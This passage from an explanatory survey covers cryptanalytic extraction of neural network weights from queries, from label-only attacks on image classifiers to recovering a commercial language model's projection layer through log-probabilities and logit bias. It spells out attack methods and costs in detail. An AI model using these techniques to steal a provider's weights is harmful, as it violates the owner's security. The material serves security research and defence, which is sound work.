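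The shortcut for the tilts saves an enormous number of queries. In a later test that did use labels, on a network with 64 inputs, each dual point took roughly 6,000 to 7,000 queries, mostly to measure the two tilts. The number of searches grows with the number of inputs, so a network with 3,072 inputs would need around 300,000 queries per dual point. The later layers of the CIFAR-10 network required millions of dual points, so the total would reach hundreds of billions of queries or more.

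### Neurons that almost never switch

The attack also needs every neuron to bend the decision boundary somewhere the attacker can find. Ito and colleagues challenged this assumption at the Crypto 2026 conference. They call a neuron persistent if it is on for almost every input and dead if it is almost always off. The attacker can ignore dead neurons because they almost always output zero, but persistent neurons keep influencing the output without revealing their weights.

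Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks, with 256 neurons in each hidden layer, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They fed the networks random inputs and recorded how often each neuron switched. In each layer, they measured how often the neuron least often off was off, and how often the neuron least often on was on. Both probabilities shrank exponentially with depth. Among a million dual points they collected, a neuron's share was proportional to how often it switched, so a neuron that is off for one input in a billion would hardly ever appear among them. If this trend holds, the number of queries needed to find every neuron grows exponentially with depth, and the attack isn't polynomial.

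The exponential growth has been measured but not proved, and it depends on drawing inputs from a Gaussian distribution. A search aimed at one particular neuron might find its switch sooner, but not if the neuron never switches.

Earlier papers had treated such neurons as a minor problem. Ito and colleagues recount that Canales-Martínez and colleagues found none in their network, and that Carlini and colleagues called them rare. Liu and colleagues observed neurons that were almost always on, but argued that the attacker didn't need to identify each one, because recovering the final layer could absorb their effect.

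Absorption works perfectly in the tiny network. Neuron A is on along both decision boundaries, so it never bends them, and the attacker finds no dual point for it. But replacing A's ReLU output with x + y − 1 doesn't change the label of any input, so the attacker can fold this linear term into the final layer.

Missing a persistent neuron causes errors when there are more layers to recover. The standard attack describes each neuron in the next layer by its weights on the current layer's outputs. If one of those outputs belongs to a missed persistent neuron, the equations lack a term. Ito and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error in the next layer's signatures, which vanishes only in special cases, such as when the missing neuron's changes are uncorrelated, on average, with those of the neuron being recovered. This error remains even with infinitely precise arithmetic.

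The researchers then hid one persistent neuron in layer 9 and tried to recover layer 10. Using more dual points reduced the error at first, but the improvement levelled off. The remaining error was smaller in wider networks, but the attacker can't choose the width of the target.

### Recovering a hidden neuron through the next layer

To supply the missing term, Ito and colleagues use bends caused by neurons in the next layer. Suppose neuron k of that layer is at its switch. Write z for the outputs of the current layer, z′ for those of the layer before it, and P for the set of persistent neurons. Then

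Σ_{i∉P} w_{k,i} z_i + Σ_{j∈P} w_{k,j}(w_j · z′ + b_j) + b_k = 0.

A persistent neuron's ReLU never changes its input, so the neuron's output is w_j · z′ + b_j. The attacker can treat z and z′ together as the inputs of neuron k and solve for all the weights at once. If there is only one persistent neuron, the solution contains its signature. With several, each neuron k gives a different mixture of their weights. The attacker can't separate these mixtures but doesn't have to, because any set of weights that spans the same space gives the same results when the ReLUs have no effect.

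Ito and colleagues tested this step, which they call cross-layer extraction, on MNIST networks with 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons in layer 4. In each case the method found the right number of persistent neurons, and the space spanned by the recovered weights differed from the true one by an angle of about 10⁻⁸. The copy is correct as long as no neuron classed as persistent or dead changes state. If there are m such neurons and each changes state with probability at most ε, the copy is correct with probability at least 1 − mε.

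This restores a weaker form of the polynomial-time claim. An attacker may be able to build a copy that matches the original network on nearly every input, but not recover the exact weights of every neuron. Ito and colleagues describe both their attack and the original as "entirely theoretical", because both assume that the attacker can locate dual points without error.

### Faster sorting of dual points

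*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the sorting problem that the Eurocrypt test had set aside. The original method compares every pair of dual points, and each comparison in a layer with d inputs involves about 2d vectors. Their method uses only the two perpendicular vectors at each dual point, translated to the input of the target layer. The neuron's weight vector must lie in the plane spanned by these two vectors. If two dual points belong to the same neuron, their planes share a line, so each comparison only has to check whether four vectors are linearly dependent.

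Their faster method estimates the weight direction from a single dual point. It takes one of the two vectors and subtracts the part that points along the other. In a wide layer, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so what remains points almost exactly along the neuron's weights. Comparing two dual points then takes a few simple multiplications. This method made more mistakes in layers of 64 neurons, where Chen, Tang and colleagues used the four-vector check for the middle layers.

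For 2,000 dual points from the CIFAR-10 network, sorting out the first layer took about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours using the original method. For 100,000 points, the original method would take an estimated 826,000 hours, or 94 years. Carlini and colleagues expected a million points to take only "weeks", but the two groups used different hardware, and the first layer, with 3,072 inputs, has the slowest comparisons.

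### Convolutional networks

Chen, Tang and colleagues also carried out the first label-only attack on convolutional networks with max pooling. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each window of the layer's output. This creates a second kind of bend, where two values in a window tie for the largest. Such a bend reveals the difference between two shifted copies of the kernel.

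Sharing weights makes the attack more efficient. In a fully connected network, the attacker needs at least two dual points from the same neuron. In a convolutional layer with a single kernel, every dual point gives information about the same few weights, whichever neuron it comes from. The attacker can tell which neuron a dual point belongs to from the zeros in its estimated weight vector, because each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image.

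They took 12.65 hours to recover both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small network design from 1998 whose kernels contain 2,550 weights. According to the figures they quote, an earlier attack by Sun and colleagues took about 191 hours to recover the second layer alone, in a version with average pooling.

The table compares the resources used in these runs with those used in the 2024 attack. For the 64-neuron layers, Chen, Tang and colleagues gave the attack the true weights of all earlier layers. For the CIFAR-10 network, they also took the boundary's tilt directly from the model, which explains why that run needed few queries.

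| Source | Network | What the attack recovered | Queries | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen, Dong and colleagues | 25,120 inputs, 4 hidden neurons | all weights | 107 million | within several hours |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | 64 inputs, 4 layers of 64 | signatures, layer 1 | 21 million | 3 minutes |
| | same network | signatures, layer 2 | 1.8 billion | 4.2 hours |
| | same network | 26 of 64 signatures, layer 3 | 4.9 billion | 6.6 hours |
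| | CIFAR-10 network | 494 of 512 signatures, layers 1 and 2 | 7 million | 10.5 hours |
| | LeNet-5 | both convolutional layers | 2.1 billion | 12.7 hours |

### Complete attacks from labels alone

Chen, Tang and colleagues supplied the earlier layers because the Eurocrypt 2025 sign recovery got some signs in the deeper layers wrong when they reran it on the 64-neuron network. These errors make the method's perfect score on the CIFAR-10 network weaker evidence that it is reliable.

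The walk along the boundary would cause further trouble for a practical attacker. An attacker who sees only labels can mistake measurement noise for a bend or step over two bends at once, and must measure the tilt again whenever an earlier neuron bends the boundary. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) removes the walk. Its method finds the signs from the dual points already collected for the signatures, usually without new queries.

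The method compares the neuron's weight direction with the perpendicular vectors on the two sides of each dual point. On the on side, the perpendicular vector includes a contribution from the neuron itself, whose size and sign vary from point to point, so the angle between the two directions varies more than on the off side. In deeper layers, the method must first correct for earlier layers stretching some directions and shrinking others. With 50 dual points per neuron, it got 506 of 510 signs right in layers 2 to 5 of an MNIST network with 128 neurons per layer, excluding persistent and dead neurons.

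Ito and colleagues combined this with cross-layer extraction and with checks that reject false signatures. They then ran the whole attack, using only labels, on networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The attack recovered every neuron except dead and almost dead ones, and each copy gave the same label as the original on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. This test is demanding in that distilled copies tend to do badly on random inputs, but it doesn't measure agreement on real images.

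Carlini and colleagues have also added a complete label-only extraction to an updated version of their paper. According to Ito and colleagues, the extracted network's weights were not learned from data. The largest trained networks extracted completely from labels in these papers therefore have 96 hidden neurons, compared with 832 in the Eurocrypt test.

All of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture, meaning the number of layers and of neurons in each. The attacker should be able to recover some of this information during the attack. Each neuron that switches often enough produces its own group of dual points, so counting the groups gives the number of such neurons in a layer, and cross-layer extraction counts the persistent ones. But none of these papers demonstrates an attack on a network of unknown architecture.

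The attacks also assume that the attacker can submit any list of numbers as input, to very high precision. An image service that accepts only ordinary files, with 256 brightness levels per colour, would not allow the tiny steps these searches need.

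## Attacks on deployed language models and the secrecy of their weights

Language models are harder to probe than image classifiers because they accept text rather than numbers. The text is split into tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can't change an input in tiny steps. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, nevertheless recovered an entire layer from each of two commercial OpenAI models. They worked from the output end of the network and used linear algebra instead of searching for critical points.

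### Recovering the projection layer

For any text, a language model computes an internal vector **g** of h numbers, where h is the hidden dimension. Its last layer, the projection layer, is a matrix W with one row per token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two gives one logit per token:

**z** = W**g**

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension. Meta's LLaMA models have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192. The model computes its long list of logits from a much shorter list of numbers, so only some lists of logits are possible.

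Take a model with a hidden dimension of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, where the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Three prompts might give these results:

| Prompt | Internal vector (hidden) | Logits (visible) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| first | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0, 3 |
| second | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5, −1 |
| third | (5, 0) | 5, 0, 5, 10, −5 |

The third list of logits is twice the second minus the first, and any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two. An attacker who keeps adding prompts finds only two independent lists, so the hidden dimension must be 2.

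In a real model, rounding errors make every list look slightly independent of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculate singular values, which measure how far the lists spread out in each independent direction. The first h values are large and the rest, which come from rounding, are tiny, so the attacker finds h by looking for the sharpest drop. For five of six open models, this gave the hidden dimension to within about one. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where the attack found 757 dimensions instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 of them.

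The logits also reveal the layer itself. Writing the first two lists side by side gives a matrix with rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4), (0, 5) and (3, −1). This is W multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the two internal vectors. The attacker can't find that 2 × 2 matrix from the logits, because a model with the matrix of logits as its last layer, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) as its internal vectors for these prompts, would give exactly the same logits. In practice, the attacker uses many prompts to reduce the rounding error, and takes a version of W from the singular value decomposition of their logits.

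For a hidden dimension of 2,048, the unknown matrix has about 4.2 million entries. Carlini and colleagues prove that no attacker can determine W exactly from the logits of a transformer, the standard design for language models. In principle, an attacker could narrow the unknown matrix down to a rotation or reflection, and so remove about half of the uncertainty, but Carlini and colleagues have no efficient way to do this.

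### Reading logits through a commercial interface

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned all the logits. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let users add a "logit bias" between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 chosen tokens, for instance to ban a word.

The attacker adds a large bias B to four tokens, which pushes them into the top five alongside the model's usual first choice. The difference between a biased token's log-probability and the first choice's equals the difference between their logits after the bias is added, so subtracting B gives the token's original logit relative to the first choice. Each query yields four logits, so one complete list for GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens would take about 25,000 queries. The attacker needs slightly more than h such lists, where h is the model's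 hidden dimension. Finding only the hidden dimension takes fewer queries, because each list needs logits for only slightly more than h tokens.

Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission to attack five models, and deleted the data afterwards.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
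| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage. After they allowed for the unknown matrix, the typical error in a weight was below 0.001, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in their tests on open models.

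The projection layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 7B it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights (about 131 million), roughly 2% of the total, and in LLaMA 65B its share is about 0.4%. The hidden dimension may be more useful to a competitor than these weights, since it tends to rise with a model's total size, which companies often keep secret.

### How providers changed their interfaces

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence they proposed was to forbid requests that use both logit bias and log-probabilities. This makes the attack about ten times more expensive but doesn't prevent it, because logit bias alone still leaks the logits. In the tiny model's first prompt, the fourth token has a logit of 0 and the highest logit is 3. The model outputs the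 fourth token once its bias exceeds 3, so an attacker who sees only the output token can find the gap by repeatedly halving the range of possible biases. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query for the main attack.

Very limited access leaks information too. Suppose users can only lower a token's logit by 1 and see the probability of the top token. Lowering a token with a probability of 10% raises a top token at 40% to about 42.7%, and the size of the rise reveals the 10%. This method recovers only about 6 bits of precision per logit, against 23 for the main attack. Carlini and colleagues also suggested misleading the attacker by padding the last layer with extra dimensions that carry only faint random noise, which made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions.

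By late 2026, the main providers' most capable models offered less access to scores. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* still lists log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens and a logit bias from −100 to 100, but notes that support varies by model. It doesn't specify whether the returned log-probabilities include the bias, as the main attack requires. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for log-probabilities when reasoning is switched on. Reasoning can't be switched off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but it can be in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

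Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* promoted log-probabilities for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A developer, J_Kvt, later asked on Google's forum why they had disappeared, in a thread titled *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply said this was intended and that log-probabilities are "no longer returned for 3.X models". Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software but ignores log-probabilities and logit bias. None of these pages gives model theft as the reason, so the restrictions may have other causes.

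### Why one layer came out so easily

Unlike Shamir's attacks, the projection-layer attack doesn't require sharp bends in the network's function or high-precision arithmetic. It can use any sufficiently varied prompts, and it worked on open models that run in 16-bit arithmetic. It succeeds because the last layer is linear and has far more outputs than inputs.

Once the attacker has the layer, they can also calculate the internal vector for any new prompt, although only in altered coordinates. In the tiny model, the third prompt's vector would appear as (−1, 2) instead of (5, 0). This is a little like peeling off a layer in Shamir's setting, but starting from the output end. The next step is much harder because the layers behind that vector aren't linear, and Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for going further.

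### Smooth activations

A transformer consists of many blocks. In each one, attention mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. The feed-forward networks are the part most similar to the networks in Shamir's papers, but they usually use smooth activation functions such as GELU or SiLU.

The activation function SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^−z) is about 9.9995 at z = 10 and about −0.0005 at z = −10, so it behaves almost exactly like ReLU far from zero. Near zero, it curves gradually where ReLU bends. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Crypto 2026), Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues compare the nearly linear zones on either side of the curve and use higher derivatives to measure the curve itself. They report recovering both weights and biases for a broad class of activation functions that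 become linear outside a narrow region. For several of these functions, signatures were easier to find than with ReLU, and the attack could identify the activation function when the attacker didn't know it.

The problem of signs remains with SiLU, even though the function is smooth. For every z, SiLU(z) = SiLU(−z) + z, so a neuron with negated weights differs from the original only by a linear term, just as with ReLU.

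This work removes one of the main objections to applying cryptanalysis to transformers, but it still deals only with plain chains of layers, in which each neuron applies its activation function to a single weighted sum.

### Feed-forward blocks taken out of the model

In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology turned the curve itself into a source of information. If a neuron has weights (2, −1), its contribution to the output's curvature is a multiple of the matrix

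[4, −2; −2, 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Either row gives the ratio of the neuron's weights. A neuron with weights (−2, 1) gives the same matrix, so the sign is again missing. Real measurements add up the matrices of all the neurons, in proportions that differ between outputs and inputs. The attacker collects several of these mixtures and searches for the ingredients they share.

They tested this on small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. With 8,193 queries, they recovered the weight directions with an average alignment of 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU, where 1 is perfect. They then kept these directions fixed, trained the rest of the block on further queries and put the copy into the original classifier. More than 92% of the modified classifier's labels matched those of the original model.

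That is far less precise than the ReLU attacks. The attacker also sent lists of numbers straight into the feed-forward block and read its raw output, which an ordinary chat interface doesn't allow. Hasan and Vassilev suggest that such access could arise when a company splits a model across machines and users can call one part separately.

Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, attacked the gated blocks found in many recent language models. Each hidden unit in such a block calculates two weighted sums of the input, z and u, and multiplies SiLU(z) by u. The attacker can find the sign of the first set of weights by querying both **x** and −**x**. Reversing the input reverses both z and u, so the average of the unit's two outputs is

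½[SiLU(z)·u − SiLU(−z)·u] = ½zu.

If the attacker has the wrong sign for the weights behind z, this average has the wrong sign too. With all the units added together, the averages give linear equations for the unknown signs. The trick works only if the block has no biases, since a bias wouldn't reverse with the input.

Shi and Fu used weights from the open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. On six Qwen layers in high-precision arithmetic, the typical error in the copy's output was below one part in 100,000, across all 1,024 inputs and 128 of the outputs. On a Llama block, they recovered all 8,192 gate directions, although they varied only 256 input coordinates. In the lower-precision formats that real systems tend to use, the typical error was between 0.3% and 4.6%, and no run reproduced every stored weight.

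These experiments use weights from real language models, so they are more relevant to deployed systems than experiments on small image classifiers. But Shi and Fu, like Hasan and Vassilev, isolated each block and queried it directly. Shi and Fu describe obtaining a block's responses from the complete model's outputs as an unsolved problem.

### Obstacles to extracting a complete transformer

To query an inner block using only prompts, an attacker would have to choose a prompt that produces the desired vector many layers later. Because prompts are discrete, even the 10 billion two-token prompts possible with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens might not include two that produce vectors close enough together to measure a slope. The attacker also can't feed the block **x** and −**x** on demand.

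The block's output then passes through the rest of the model. Residual connections add a block's input to its output, and an attacker could subtract that input only if they knew it. Normalisation steps rescale a vector using all of its entries, so a change in one entry affects the rest. Attention calculates how strongly each token should influence the others, which depends on the text. Attacks on feed-forward networks have no method for handling any of these parts.

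Commercial interfaces also make extraction harder by returning sampled text. A chat model usually picks its next token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can give different answers. Older interfaces let users reduce this randomness through a "temperature" setting, but the GPT-6 models don't accept the setting while reasoning. Their visible answer then depends on the reasoning they generate first as well as on the prompt.

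Size would be a serious problem even without these obstacles. The single Llama block in Shi and Fu's test has 8,192 hidden units, and a language model contains many blocks. The largest trained networks extracted completely from labels have 96 hidden neurons.

### Intrusion and distillation

Someone who wants the weights of a large model has better options than querying it. An intruder or a dishonest employee who copies the file gets every weight exactly, including those that no query can determine. Changes to the public interface do not prevent this. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American policy institute RAND, lists 38 distinct ways to attack the security of model weights and sets out five levels of protection. Partial intrusions can also reveal information about a model. Carlini and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues in which an attacker running programs on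 the same server as a model recovered the sizes of all its hidden layers.

Distillation, which trains a copy on the model's answers, requires no break-in and no knowledge of the architecture. It works with ordinary text, so hiding log-probabilities doesn't prevent it. It is also a routine commercial technique. OpenAI's API lets customers store a model's answers for use in the company's own distillation product. A provider can quickly remove a logit bias setting, but it can't easily withhold the answers it sells, which are all that distillation needs from the model.

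Combining extraction with distillation might give an attacker a better copy than either alone. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) recovered some of a network's weight directions with a version of the label-only attack, then held them fixed while training the remaining weights on the original's labels. On two CIFAR-10 classifiers, the copies agreed with the originals on 56% and 58% of labels. This beat their distillation baseline but is still poor agreement for a copy. The comparison also favours extraction, because their program had access to the original's gradients, internal activations and weights, which an attacker limited to queries would not have.

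To be worth using against language models, cryptanalysis would have to offer something that distillation doesn't, such as the exact weights. So far, queries have recovered only the last layer. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether attacks like theirs are a greater threat than distillation.

### Disagreement over practical importance

The security technologist Schneier (2024), in *Model Extraction from Neural Networks*, found the result of Shamir's first attack very interesting but called the attack "much more theoretical than practical". Later work has mostly supported that judgment, since complete attacks have succeeded only on networks much smaller than the one in Shamir's test.

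Researchers who develop these attacks take the threat more seriously. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in the paper on Shamir's second attack, describe networks as valuable assets that are exposed to parameter theft because they are publicly accessible. Asselineau and colleagues argue that neither using a smooth activation function nor keeping the choice of function secret effectively protects a network. Their argument follows the usual practice in cryptography, which is to take a weakness seriously before anyone can exploit it at full scale. A provider can't conclude from the failure of today's attacks that its weights are safe from queries.

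Aysu, who co-developed the TraintoDefend method, argues in AlphaGalileo's *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI* that providers need defences now because adding them after a theft is too late. This strongly supports easy precautions, such as withholding scores that few customers need. It gives less support to using TraintoDefend itself, which Wu and colleagues have broken, or to retraining large language models against an attack that can't yet reach their inner layers.

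The theft of the projection layer is the best evidence that the risk extends beyond small laboratory networks. Although Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences from learning that layer, the attack recovered exact information about models whose internals OpenAI and Google were trying to keep secret. It combined log-probabilities and logit bias, which the companies had offered as harmless conveniences.
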